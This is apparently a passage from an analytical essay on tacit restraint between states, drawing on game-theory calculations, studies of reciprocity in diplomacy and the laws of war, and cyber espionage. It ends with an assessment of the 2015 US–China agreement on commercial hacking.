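A third state can also cause a false alarm. Let *h* now be the chance that B blames A in a round when A violates, and *w* the chance that B blames A for someone else's act in a round when A holds back. With permanent punishment and a δ of 0.9, A has reason to hold back only if *h* − 2*w* is at least 0.11. If B never blames A wrongly, it needs to catch only 11 per cent of A's violations. It needs to catch 31 per cent if it blames A wrongly in one round out of ten, and 71 per cent if it does so in three out of ten. Once *w* exceeds 44 per cent, A does better by violating, even if B always catches it.

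Those calculations treat the third state's conduct as fixed. Baliga and colleagues ask how it would change. In their model, one defender faces several potential attackers, one of which may get a chance to strike. The defender then sees a clue, or nothing, and estimates how likely each suspect is to be guilty. It wants to retaliate against the culprit but would be worse off if it hit an innocent state, so it retaliates only when it is sure enough of a suspect's guilt.

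This gives potential attackers a reason to attack more when others do. Suppose two states attack equally often, and the defender finds a clue that fits both. Each is 50 per cent likely to be guilty. If one of them starts attacking three times as often, the probability that it is guilty rises to 75 per cent and the other's falls to 25. The other state can now attack at less risk, so it attacks more. The researchers therefore argue that a defender cannot deter its adversaries one at a time.

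Some states deliberately exploit such suspicion. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence attacked computers during the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea and routed the attack through North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was a plausible culprit because it had hacked other targets before. In the model, impostors prefer to imitate states that are aggressive, easy to imitate, or normally easy to detect and identify, because a clue pointing to such a state is convincing.

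Better detection can make matters worse. In one example, Israel and Saudi Arabia might attack Iran, which retaliates only if it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks, and the rest leave clue 1. Saudi attacks are equally likely to go unnoticed, leave clue 1 or leave clue 2. Israel attacks at 80 per cent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50 per cent. Iran is therefore 76 per cent sure that Israel attacked if it sees clue 1 and certain that Saudi Arabia did if it sees clue 2, so it retaliates in both cases.

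Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but these leave clue 2. At the old attack rates, the probability that an attack leaving that clue was Saudi would be only 38 per cent, so Iran stops retaliating when it sees clue 2. No longer at risk of retaliation, Saudi Arabia attacks whenever it can. More of the attacks that leave clue 1 are now Saudi, so Iran's confidence that Israel is responsible for them falls to 62 per cent, which is too low for it to retaliate. Israel then also attacks whenever it can, and Iran punishes none of its attacks even though it now detects them all.

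More precise evidence can also lead to more attacks when there is only one suspect. Suppose the United States retaliates for some attacks that appear to come from North Korean servers, and then learns to recognise a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use. Finding the code makes it certain that North Korea was responsible, but if it doesn't find the code, it becomes more inclined to think the attack was a false alarm and retaliates less often. Because the code is hard to find, North Korea gains more from this doubt than it loses when the code is found. In the researchers' example, its attack rate rises from 25 to 33 per cent.

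Other improvements always strengthen deterrence in the model. These include reducing false alarms, and detecting more attacks if the defender correctly attributes the newly detected ones or its ability to identify culprits stays the same. But the defender can be better off missing an attack than detecting one it cannot attribute confidently enough to respond to, because the unsolved case makes its evidence against other suspects less reliable.

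These examples use numbers chosen to show that such reversals are possible, so they do not indicate how often reversals happen. In the model, attackers also know how good the defender's detection is, which real governments can only estimate. The model has a single round, and an attacker cannot change the risk of being punished for other states' attacks, so that risk does not affect its decision. In a continuing relationship the risk matters because it makes restraint less rewarding, as the calculation with *w* showed.

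Baliga and colleagues also find that a defender that can commit to a policy in advance suffers fewer attacks from every suspect, because it can threaten to retaliate in cases where it would otherwise hesitate. But with fewer real attacks, a larger share of the ambiguous signs are false alarms, so after some signs it should retaliate less often than it would without the commitment. It should direct its extra threats at the states it can most easily deter, such as those whose attacks are easy to trace, even if others are more aggressive. *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, the same researchers' article for policymakers, warned the United States that if it concentrated on China and Russia and answered every cyberattack with force, it would tempt other adversaries to attack and might retaliate against the wrong one.

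## How often do states at odds return restraint?

To find out whether governments really answer each other in kind, political scientists have turned diplomatic history into numbers. They score each reported act of one government towards another on a scale from violent conflict to close cooperation, and add up the scores for each week or month. They then check whether one side's past conduct helps to predict the other's next move. In its simplest form, the equation is

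B's conduct now = *a* × B's conduct last month + *b* × A's conduct last month

where *a* is inertia, the tendency of a government to carry on as before, and *b* is reciprocity. If *b* is close to zero, B takes no notice of A.

Goldstein and Freeman (1991), in *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations*, applied a fuller version of this method to the three main powers of the Cold War. They found that all three behaved with a fairly stable mix of bureaucratic routine and reciprocity. None of them became more cooperative in response to hostility, according to a survey by Crescenzi, Best and Kwon (2010), *Reciprocity in International Studies*. That counts against the idea that great powers give way when a rival bullies them.

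The responses were weak, however. In a later study of the United States and China, Goldstein found strong inertia and responses well short of full reciprocity. A weak response can still deter if it lasts. Suppose A breaks a limit once, gaining 2 points with the standard payoffs, and loses only 0.75 points from B's response in the next round instead of the full 3. At a δ of 0.95, A comes out ahead. But if 70 per cent of B's hostility carries over from each round to the next, A's total loss is about 2.1 points, which outweighs the gain. Goldstein similarly concluded from his own formal model that limited reciprocity works nearly as well as full reciprocity between states that care about the future.

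Other researchers, using different methods, found no such month-by-month exchange. Sheen Rajmaira and Michael Ward concluded in 1990 that the three powers mostly followed their own past behaviour. Each pair returned to its normal level of hostility after a crisis, and that level drifted slowly over the years. They saw reciprocity as a long-term norm that sets the general tone of a relationship. Crescenzi and colleagues also list four earlier studies of the superpowers that found no reciprocity, at least two of them about military spending or arms races. Russell Leng found that when states in a crisis do respond in kind, they return threats more strongly than concessions.

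Reciprocity appears in regional wars too, though outside powers complicate it. Goldstein and Jon Pevehouse's 1997 study of the Bosnian war found some evidence that Serb forces responded in kind to the international community. Serb attacks on Bosnia were also followed by hostile acts from the international community against the Serbs. That punishment came from much stronger third parties, so it was coercion at least as much as reciprocity between the warring sides.

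*Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97* (Goldstein, Pevehouse and colleagues, 2001) studied 12 pairs of adversaries and neighbours. It found reciprocity in nearly every pair with a sustained conflict, but this did not predict whether relations would improve. Reciprocity includes returning hostile acts as well as cooperative ones. Long-term cooperation grew only where the states responded to each other, to the United States or to both, and even then it did not always grow.

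### Keeping the rules in wartime

Scores for diplomatic conduct mix insults and trade talks with real harm. The political scientist James Morrow collected data closer to the subject. *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow 2009) covers the wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. For each pair of enemies, Morrow and his assistants graded how well each side kept the rules on nine issues, such as prisoners, gas and the treatment of civilians. France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War is one case.

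No violations were found in 41 per cent of the 947 cases with usable evidence. In 32 per cent the violations were minor or infrequent, in 21 per cent major ones were frequent, and in 6 per cent the side ignored the rule altogether. Enemies tended to behave alike. On this four-grade scale, the two sides had the same grade 54 per cent of the time, compared with about a third of the time if their conduct had been unrelated. They were within one grade of each other 93 per cent of the time.

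Some of that likeness arose because both sides were fighting the same war, not because of reciprocity. Morrow therefore used a statistical model that allowed for the issue, the balance of power, the type of government, the intensity of the fighting and the effect of each side's conduct on the other's. Reciprocity remained, and it was strongest where both states had ratified the relevant treaty. There, when one side went from full compliance to none, the other's conduct worsened by roughly one grade on a four-grade scale. This response was between 28 and 162 per cent stronger than where one state or neither had ratified.

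States still responded to violations of rules they had not both accepted, but less reliably. This is a reason for caution about tacit restraint, which has no treaty behind it. Signing a treaty did little by itself, and Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) reports that ratification did not change how non-democracies behaved.

How well states kept a rule depended about as much on its subject as on reciprocity. States kept the rules on chemical and biological weapons best, followed by those on armistices, conduct at sea and aerial bombing. They did worse on cultural property, the wounded and prisoners, and worst on civilians. Morrow explains the order by how easily individuals can break each rule. A soldier cannot use gas unless his commanders issue it, but any soldier with a rifle can shoot a prisoner. When individuals can easily break a rule, the enemy cannot tell whether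 the government is trying to keep it, and this uncertainty sets off cycles of retaliation.

Control over soldiers does not help if the government itself decides to break the rule. Overall compliance was still high in about two-thirds of cases where individuals committed the violations, but it was low or absent in nearly three-fifths of cases where the violations were state policy.

The good record on gas partly reflects how Morrow counted. He assumed that any state could have made gas, so he recorded full compliance whenever the specialist histories mentioned no use of it. By contrast, he did not count a state without an air force as having obeyed the rules on bombing. Some of the states that appear to have held back from using gas may have had none.

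### Gas, bombers and submarines

Britain and Germany both had gas in the Second World War, and neither used it on the battlefields of Europe. Two other limits failed. Both countries had accepted a rule that a submarine must get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. On the first day of war between them, a German submarine captain disobeyed his orders and torpedoed the British liner *Athenia* without warning. Germany dropped its remaining restrictions over the following months. Both governments had also said they would not bomb civilians. In August 1940 German aircraft bombed London, apparently by mistake. The British bombed Berlin the next night, and in September Germany began its sustained bombing of London.

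The contrast fits Morrow's argument about individuals, since a single crew could break either of the limits that failed. The timing also fits, because violations tend to come early in a war, according to his later book, *Order within Anarchy*. But mistakes by a few crews cannot explain years of deliberate attacks on ships and cities. The lack of a treaty cannot explain them either, because the submarine rule was in a treaty.

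Fear of retaliation explains part of the difference. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Japan used it in China, against enemies who could not reply in kind. Britain and Germany could both have retaliated with gas. But they bombed each other's cities even though both could retaliate for that too.

In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro looked for the answer in each armed service's culture, its settled idea of how it ought to fight. That culture shaped the service's plans and its advice to political leaders. The Royal Air Force believed in strategic bombing and pushed to do more of it. The German navy had prepared its submarines to attack merchant shipping. Neither the British nor the German army thought much of gas, which would slow a mobile campaign and burden its own troops. In Legro's view, the limit on gas lasted because no powerful service wanted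 to break it.

Richard Price argued in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that gas had acquired a moral stigma that other, equally cruel weapons lacked. His best evidence comes from the Pacific, where the United States did not use gas against Japanese troops dug into island caves. That restraint is hard to explain by reciprocity, because Japan had little means of retaliating by then. Italy's use of gas in Ethiopia and Japan's in China are hard to reconcile with a taboo, unless it protected only enemies whom the attacker regarded as civilised, which Price thought was part of its history.

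Retaliation can also have little to do with restoring a limit. A 1942 Japanese law made air raids on the country punishable by death, and a Japanese colonel later testified that it was meant to discourage further raids. According to Morrow, the same colonel led the beheading of 17 captured American airmen at Fukuoka on 15 August 1945, after the emperor had announced Japan's surrender and there were no more raids to prevent. We cannot tell from figures on who responded to whom whether a reprisal was revenge or was intended to make the other side respect the limit again.

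### Hacking without escalation

Cyber operations seem a likely place to find tacit restraint, because states hack each other often and have not gone to war over it. In *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict Between Rival Antagonists, 2001–11*, Valeriano and Maness (2014) found that only 20 of 126 active rivals had engaged in cyber conflict, and they took the limited number and severity of the incidents as a sign of restraint. According to the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, a later version of their data contains 433 incidents, of which 61 per cent are espionage and 28 per cent are simple disruption.

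Some American strategists go further and see a tacit agreement. In *Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining*, Fischerkeller and Harknett (2018) argued that because states share the same networks and are in constant contact, each has to operate all the time to protect its interests. In their view, each state thereby shows its rivals what it will do and what it will tolerate, and limits take shape as a result. They thought formal talks were poorly suited to this contest because America's adversaries had rejected any substantial rules. They advised the United States to choose the type and timing of its own operations with this bargaining in mind.

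They call the result "agreed competition". Fischerkeller (2018) traces the idea to the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn's "agreed battle". The main limit is that nobody crosses the threshold of armed conflict. Kahn did not require the two sides to share a complete understanding, or even to trade concessions consciously. That makes the claim easier to defend, but it also means that such an agreement may involve no reciprocity.

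In a follow-up article for Lawfare, Fischerkeller and Harknett inferred the agreement from the fact that states pursue their interests without resorting to war. This is the weakest step in their argument, since governments have many reasons to avoid war that have nothing to do with hacking. An article in War on the Rocks also favoured constant engagement but considered the fait accompli, in which a state takes what it wants before the victim can stop it, a more accurate concept. Another Lawfare article welcomed tacit bargaining but disputed that there is an agreed competition confined to cyberspace. Research on the Cold War gives that objection some support, because the United States often responded to Soviet military acts by acting in a different field.

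The lack of escalation may have simpler causes. Many cyber operations do damage that the victim can repair, so the victim has little reason to retaliate. Valeriano and Jensen, in *Deescalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology*, argue that cyber operations work as weak signals in a crisis, letting a government show commitment without doing anything more drastic. A victim may also fail to notice an attack, or respond to it in secret. The data also depend on what becomes public, and *Operationalizing cyber conflict escalation* (2026) argues that researchers have rarely measured escalation with transparent, repeatable rules.

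Even if there is an agreed competition, its main limit is far above theft. A book review in War on the Rocks gives examples of what happens below that limit, including the theft of intellectual property, North Korea's cryptocurrency heists and the destruction of Iranian centrifuges. On this reading, states have tacitly learned to put up with rivals stealing their secrets.

### Telling restraint from its look-alikes

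A long peace is poor evidence of restraint. Suppose an observer thinks a rival is equally likely to be unable to attack a target or to be choosing not to. A rival that is unable to attack never will, while one that is holding back might still lapse in one year out of ten. After ten years without an attack, the chance that the rival is holding back has fallen from 50 per cent to 26.

When both sides kept the rules, Morrow also could not tell whether each feared the other's response or would have behaved well anyway. Reciprocity is therefore easiest to see where restraint has already broken down, so a count is likely to miss the cases that matter most, in which reciprocity kept both sides restrained.

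Better evidence would come from what a state could have done, what its officials proposed, and what it did when circumstances changed.

| Why a state leaves a target alone | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| It is unable to attack | It has no suitable weapon or access, and attacks soon after getting one |
| It has no interest in attacking | It has the means, but its planners never ask to use them, even after the rival attacks |
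| The rival deters it with a wider threat, such as war | It holds back even though the rival does not |
| Its military culture or a taboo forbids the attack | It spares even enemies who could not retaliate |
| It is exercising tacit restraint | Officials reject a useful attack because the rival would stop holding back; the state answers a breach and stops when the rival does |

Official records do not always show a single reason for restraint. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider using gas against Germany. They advised against it, partly because they doubted it would help and partly because Germany would retaliate. Churchill grumbled that he could not prevail against the parsons and the warriors at the same time. Morality, military judgement and fear of retaliation all favoured restraint, and historians cannot test whether Britain would have held back without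 one of them.

Most of the relevant records on cyber operations are still secret. Investigators sometimes find that an intruder controlled a system but did no damage. This shows that the intruder could have done damage, but a spy who wants to keep listening would behave the same way as a state keeping to a limit.

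## Why do states keep espionage out of treaties?

Governments have signed treaties on poison gas, submarine warfare and prisoners of war, but none that sets general limits on spying in peacetime. Most governments punish foreign spies while sending their own abroad. *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold War* (Chesterman, 2006) quotes a CIA lawyer who told Congress in 1975 that espionage is "nothing but the violation of someone else's laws".

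The laws of war allow a state to send spies and allow the enemy to punish the ones it catches, after a trial. Under a rule that goes back to the American Civil War, a spy who returns to his own army and is captured later counts as an ordinary prisoner of war, and the enemy cannot punish him for the earlier spying.

### Is spying legal?

Lawyers draw different conclusions from the lack of a peacetime treaty on spying. *Confronting and Adapting* (Deeks 2016) describes some who consider spying lawful because no rule forbids it, and others who think states have a positive right to spy because so many of them do it. Opponents answer that a state's duty to respect foreign territory binds all its officials, including its spies.

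Both camps can cite a 1927 judgment by the Permanent Court of International Justice on a collision at sea. Defenders of spying cite its statement that states may act as they see fit unless a rule prohibits it. Chesterman quotes another passage, that a state may not exercise its power on foreign territory unless a rule permits it. Together, the two passages would forbid sending an agent across a border but allow listening from the open sea. Forcese (2011) similarly concluded in *International Law and Intelligence Collection* that legality depends on where and how a state spies.

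Radsan (2007), a former CIA lawyer, concludes in *The Unresolved Equation of Espionage and International Law* that peacetime espionage is neither legal nor illegal. He notes that writers on both sides of the question hedge, and argues that if spying were truly lawful, no state should prosecute people for it. That doesn't quite follow, since the law of war lets an army send spies and punish the enemy's. Chesterman suggests that states may prosecute spies simply to make spying riskier, without claiming that it breaks international law.

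Hacking has reopened the argument, because a spy can now copy files in another country without leaving home. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), an influential study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought copying data from a foreign server does not violate sovereignty if it has no harmful effects there. But in January 2024 the African Union's Peace and Security Council unanimously adopted the *Common African Position on the Application of International Law*, which says that a state acts unlawfully if it gains any unauthorised access to computer systems on another state's territory.

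*Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (Terry, 2024) supports the African view. Terry argues that a military plane breaks the law by crossing a border without permission, even if it damages nothing, and that the same should apply to a hacker. France and Iran also reject the test of harmful effects. Terry adds China and Russia because both objected to a clause in a cybercrime treaty that sometimes lets one state read data stored in another without that state's consent. Their objection is weak evidence of their views on spying, and EU Cyber Direct describes China as reluctant to say how existing law applies to cyber operations.

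By the Council of Europe's count, 35 states and two international organisations have published their views on how the law applies. These statements are a poor guide to what the same governments do. Terry describes France and Iran as major cyber actors, and China and Russia as well known for massive cyber espionage. Continued spying does not create a right to spy either, because secret conduct does not count towards customary law. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Why silence isn't always golden* explains that customary law grows out of claims that states make openly and other states accept or dispute.

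### Why governments avoid a treaty

Verification is the most obvious obstacle. Brown and Friedman point out that a nuclear programme needs radioactive material and thousands of staff, whereas a base for cyber warfare could look much like a college dormitory. A ban on spying would be even harder to check, because the victim of a successful operation does not know about it. Deeks argues that a state is less likely to accept a limit if it would struggle to detect violations.

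A victim that detects spying may be unable to prove it without revealing how it knows. In 1998, Chesterman recounts, a newspaper reported that American intelligence could monitor Osama bin Laden's satellite phone, and bin Laden soon stopped using it. A government that publishes its evidence of a breach risks losing its source too, so it may say and do nothing, which weakens deterrence. In the earlier calculation, with a δ of 0.9, the victim had to catch a violator in about 11 per cent of rounds. If it acts on only one discovery in four, it has to catch the violator in 44 per cent of rounds. The problem would arise even during negotiations, because negotiators could hardly discuss which methods to ban without hinting at the ones their own side uses.

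A government that signed a treaty on spying would be admitting that it spies. Governments seldom claim a right to spy, presumably because spying breaks the victim's laws. If a treaty allowed some kinds of spying, they would have to defend those kinds in public, and if it banned every kind, most would be making a promise they did not intend to keep. A treaty would also normally bind strong and weak states alike, though some can spy far more effectively than others. Koremenos (2011) quotes the legal scholar Jacob Katz Cogan's view that informal agreements reflect differences in power that states cannot acknowledge formally.

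Many governments may not want limits on spying anyway. Spying warns them of attacks, and Deeks expects the states that are best at it to resist regulation most. If two states would rather both spy than both stop, neither has a reason to reciprocate restraint. The legal scholars Glenn Sulmasy and John Yoo suggest in *Counterintuitive* that international regulation of intelligence could make conflict more likely. Christopher Baker argues, in Radsan's summary, that states can sign arms control agreements partly because spying lets them check whether the other side is complying.

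Informal agreements are also quicker to reach and easier to change. Lipson's *Why are some international agreements informal?* (1991) called them the most common form of international cooperation and the least studied. The United States and the Soviet Union ended the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 with an informal agreement, in which the United States promised to remove missiles from Turkey. The two governments kept that part secret, and it might not have survived a debate in the US Senate. Flexibility is especially useful in agreements about espionage, because a detailed list of forbidden methods would soon be out of date. But a government can also drop an informal commitment more easily.

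Until recently the public demanded few limits on espionage, because governments mostly spied on each other. Deeks thinks the bulk collection of ordinary people's data has changed this. She argues that states should interpret the law strictly when they spy on private individuals, but keep more freedom when they spy on other governments, which can better defend themselves.

### Secrets that both sides keep

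Secrecy can also help two governments limit a conflict. During the Korean War, Moscow and Washington hid the involvement of Soviet pilots from the public, though not from each other. Carson found similar behaviour in other conflicts, including the war in Afghanistan in the 1980s. According to War on the Rocks, the Reagan administration decided in 1985 to give the Afghan rebels more sophisticated weapons and try to force the Soviet army out, but it still concealed some of its activities to avoid escalation.

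Carson argues that most such concealment mainly hides the act from the public and does not fool the rival. If only the two governments know about a hostile act, the victim can ignore it or answer it quietly. Keeping the secret also shows the rival that the victim wants the conflict to stay limited. A treaty would make hostile acts harder to ignore, since each one the victim let pass would be a breach of a public promise.

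Carson's cases concern covert fighting, but something similar happened with a spy plane. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 that was flying 20,000 metres above its territory. The US government, which had always denied making such flights, said it had lost a weather plane. It was caught lying when the pilot turned out to be alive. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, publicly accepted that President Eisenhower had not known about the flight, perhaps to leave him a way out. The affair still led to a debate in the UN Security Council and the cancellation of a summit meeting. The United States did not protest against the downing of the plane or the pilot's trial, which suggests that both governments recognised the same unwritten rule about spy planes caught over foreign territory.

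### What unwritten rules cost

Rivals with only unwritten rules may disagree about where the limit is. In April 2001 a US Navy surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter about 70 nautical miles from Hainan, outside China's 12-mile territorial waters but within the 200-mile zone where it has economic rights. China held that spying there was unlawful, and the United States disagreed. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on Hainan, where Chinese authorities detained its crew for 11 days and took much of the aircraft apart.

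The two governments also had no agreed way to settle the matter. The United States wrote that it was "very sorry". China claimed $1 million, the Americans offered $34,567, and they never resolved the claim.

Aggressive hacking raises the same difficulty, because its victims have no settled rule for when or how strongly to respond. The think tank interface observes that states may largely accept political espionage, but that many current operations are more aggressive, though still short of armed conflict. Its example is Volt Typhoon, a campaign against American critical infrastructure that the United States attributes to China.

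Unwritten rules also depend on people who remember them. Radsan describes spies as members of one guild with implied standards, and thinks that CIA and KGB officers had more in common with each other than with lawyers and accountants at home. Chesterman finds signs of shared "rules of the game" in the Cold War practice of exchanging captured agents, though he admits some of the evidence is anecdotal. Neither examines what happens when these officers retire. On the Western Front, departing battalions explained the local truces to their replacements, but a newly hired hacker may never learn what an earlier generation of spies thought acceptable.

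Publicity can force a government to respond to something it might have tolerated in private. In early 2023, Americans could see a Chinese surveillance balloon crossing their country. US officials called it a clear violation of sovereignty and international law, and a fighter eventually shot it down. Spy satellites pass over the same military bases as the balloon did, but according to Chesterman, no state had formally protested against one as of 2006.

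### Would a written promise help?

Supporters of written commitments say that clear limits prevent accidents. The UK government has argued that clearer boundaries of lawful conduct in cyberspace reduce the risk of miscalculation and make the consequences of crossing them clearer. Lipson pointed out that putting a promise in writing can also increase the damage to a state's reputation if it breaks that promise. The legal scholar Andrew Guzman finds it puzzling that states so often choose non-binding terms or leave out monitoring, when international law gives them few other ways to make a promise credible.

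Suppose that a government loses one point in reputation when it breaks a written promise. With the standard payoffs, the temptation payoff falls from 5 to 4, and the δ needed under permanent punishment falls from 1/2 to 1/3. But the violator loses reputation with other states only if they hear about the breach. If the victim detects every breach but discloses only one in ten, the expected loss is a tenth of a point, and the δ needed is still 0.49.

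The laws of war are a limited guide to spying because of the same problem. Morrow found stronger reciprocity where both enemies had ratified a treaty, but many of the acts he studied, such as bombing a city, were impossible to hide from the victim.

The American law professor Jack Goldsmith argued in a 2011 essay for the Hoover Institution that a treaty restraining governments' cyber operations was not feasible. He thought that states' interests in regulating electronic communications clashed too deeply, that the United States would have to accept severe constraints on itself to get anything in return, and that nobody could verify compliance. Opinio Juris' *A Cybersecurity Treaty?* (2011) adds that a state able to cheat undetected has a reason to want a treaty, because it would restrain only the states that took it seriously. The Soviet Union, for example, joined the 1972 convention banning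 biological weapons and then ran a large secret programme to make them.

These objections are weaker against a looser bargain. After Russia interfered in the 2016 US presidential election, Goldsmith himself proposed that the United States restrain its own operations if its adversaries did the same, according to The Strategy Bridge's *Negotiating an Advance*. Two governments can state such a limit without a treaty, which gives them an explicit limit to cite and avoids ratification. They would still have to detect breaches, and breaking an informal promise would probably harm the violator's reputation less than breaking a treaty.

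### The kinds of spying that states have limited

States have had more success regulating spies who work from embassies. Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961, the host country may limit an embassy's staff, restrict where diplomats travel and expel any of them without giving a reason. In return, diplomats have immunity, and Chesterman found no recorded case of one being prosecuted for espionage. Governments expel suspected spies instead, and the other side responds by expelling diplomats too. In March 2001, after discovering that the FBI agent Robert Hanssen had been spying for Moscow, the United States ordered four Russian diplomats to leave within ten days and another 46 by 1 July. Russia expelled the same numbers of Americans by the same deadlines.

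Mutual expulsion of diplomats is close to tit for tat. It is workable partly because the host knows who the diplomats are and can remove them without a trial or public evidence. The other side can also match the number exactly, so both can tell when the exchange is over. And each has its own people in the other's capital, who would suffer if the expulsions went too far.

Arms control treaties, by contrast, protected some kinds of spying. In two agreements of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means of verification", a euphemism for spy satellites and similar methods, and not to deliberately hide what those methods were meant to check. A 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles let each side ask the other up to six times a year to open the roofs of certain missile shelters and leave the missiles on view for 12 hours. The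 Open Skies treaty of 1992 let members fly a fixed quota of unarmed observation flights over each other's territory. The cameras had to be ones that all members could buy, and any member could have the pictures. The treaty had 34 members by 2005, but the United States and Russia have since left.

Such arrangements were possible because both sides wanted the information to flow and could see whether the other was cooperating. The limits on diplomats and flights also concern how a state spies, which the other side can often observe. It is much harder to check what a state takes and what it does with the material. A stolen file looks the same whether a spy agency passes it to a ministry or to a company. Cyber Law Toolkit's *Peacetime cyber espionage* explains that many experts see no distinction in general international law between stealing a company's secrets and stealing a government's. In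 2015 the United States and China tried to draw that distinction in an informal understanding.

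## Did the 2015 US–China understanding on commercial hacking work?

The dispute behind the understanding had become public two years earlier. In February 2013 the American security company Mandiant traced years of hacking of companies to Unit 61398 of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). Some of the hackers had made this easier by checking their personal Facebook and Twitter accounts through the army's hacking network. In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five of the unit's officers on charges of stealing trade secrets from Westinghouse, U.S. Steel and other companies, the first time it had charged foreign officials with commercial hacking. China denied the accusations, called the United States the "real hacking empire" and suspended a joint working group on cybersecurity, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

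Washington then threatened sanctions. In April 2015 President Obama authorised them against people and companies that profit from cyber theft, and by late August newspapers were reporting that his officials meant to use them against Chinese targets. On 16 September, nine days before he was due to appear with President Xi Jinping at the White House, Obama called the alleged thefts "an act of aggression that has to stop" (Congressional Research Service, *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*). Sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's first summit in Washington. Segal and Laskai write in *A New Old Threat* that Beijing responded by sending Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's most senior officials, to negotiate.

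### What the two presidents promised

On 25 September 2015 the two governments announced that neither would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other confidential business information, to give companies a competitive advantage (White House, *FACT SHEET*, 2015). A theft broke the promise only if a government carried it out or knowingly backed it and the aim was commercial. The promise did not cover hacking a foreign ministry or, apparently, copying a company's weapon designs for an army.

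The two sides also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime, to set up a hotline and to hold high-level talks twice a year. The talks were meant to review how quickly and how well each side answered requests, but the two sides did not agree on any way to check whether either government was still stealing.

At the press conference, Obama said the question now was whether actions would follow the words, and he kept the sanctions in reserve. Xi had told him that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people. Obama accepted this and asked only that the state not sponsor hacking and that it act against private hackers when it learned of them (USC US-China Institute, *Barack Obama and Xi Jinping, Joint Press Conference, September 25, 2015*, 2015). The concession was reasonable, but it gave a government that wanted to go on stealing a reason to use hackers it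 could disown. Xi's remarks, as interpreted, also left out the condition about commercial advantage, so taken literally they would have banned the theft of weapon designs too.

### Spying for security and spying for companies

The distinction in the promise came from the United States. When reporters asked Attorney General Eric Holder in 2014 how the Chinese officers differed from the National Security Agency (NSA), he answered that all nations gather intelligence, but that these men had used intelligence tools "to gain commercial advantage" (eWEEK's *Justice Department Charges Chinese Military Officers With Hacking*). On this view, a government may spy on a foreign economy but may not give what it steals to a company to help it beat its competitors.

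Hardly any other country had endorsed this rule before 2015, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China Cyber Deal Takes Norm Against Economic Espionage Global*, and international law did not contain it. The rule was also easy to see as self-serving, because documents that Edward Snowden leaked from the NSA in 2013 revealed that the United States spied on foreign companies to prepare for trade negotiations. Such spying also helps a country's businesses, though no single firm receives the files.

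China officially counts economic security as part of national security. In 2012, for example, the state oil company CNOOC asked Chinese military intelligence for information on American oil and gas companies to strengthen its position in negotiations, according to a US trade investigation cited by The Strategist, an Australian security policy website. A Chinese official could call this request a matter of national security, even though an American official would call it commercial espionage.

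The promise was also unequal. Obama said that the United States did not spy for commercial gain, so the promise required nothing new of it and gave it no matching restraint to withdraw if China cheated. With the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs, China gets 5 points a round by stealing, instead of 3 by holding back, for as long as the United States refuses to steal in return. China would be better off holding back only if theft was linked to sanctions, or to some other penalty outside hacking, with an expected loss of more than 2 points a round.

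### What happened to the hacking

The best public figures come from FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). FireEye, which by then owned Mandiant, studied 72 groups that it believed were based in China or worked for Chinese interests. It found 262 network break-ins by these groups between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States and the rest in 25 other countries or territories. The table combines these findings with monthly figures from the same report, as given in MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016) and Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*.

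| Date | Active intrusions in the month | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | 60 | Mandiant exposes Unit 61398 |
| September 2013 | Just over 70, the peak | Snowden's leaks are in the news |
| Mid-2014 | Sustained decline begins | The United States has just indicted five officers |
| Early September 2015 | 10 | Washington is threatening sanctions |
| May 2016 | Fewer than 10 | The promise is eight months old |

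On these figures, at least 85 per cent of the fall came before the agreement. The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West* describes a slower decline, from more than 60 operations in 2013 to just over 30 in early 2015, about two dozen around the time of the agreement, and then a handful. On that account, the agreement could explain more of the fall, but well over half still came before it. The article concludes that the agreement "locked in a trend" rather than starting one.

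FireEye counted break-ins whether or not the hackers took anything, and it included spying on governments as well as companies, so its figures measure compliance only indirectly. It saw mainly its own customers' networks. The monthly figures must include ongoing intrusions as well as new ones, since 262 new ones in more than three years would average only six or seven a month. The figures would therefore fall if companies found and expelled old intruders, even if the hackers were trying as hard as ever.

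Other evidence suggests that the fall was real. The director of the NSA testified in April 2016 that hacking from China had declined. In August FireEye announced that it would lay off about a tenth of its staff. Its executives blamed the drop in Chinese activity, even though saying so would not help a security company attract customers.

But the hacking did not stop. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 China-based groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. In April and May 2016, three groups entered the networks of four companies that make semiconductors or the chemicals used in them, though FireEye saw no data leave. A group also gathered files about navigation software at an American technology company, probably to steal them.

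It is unclear whether that last case broke the promise, because navigation software is useful to both armies and manufacturers. FireEye said that it could not classify such spying without knowing how the thief used the data. By contrast, soldiers could tell when an army had broken Schelling's "no gas" limit.

### Why did it fall?

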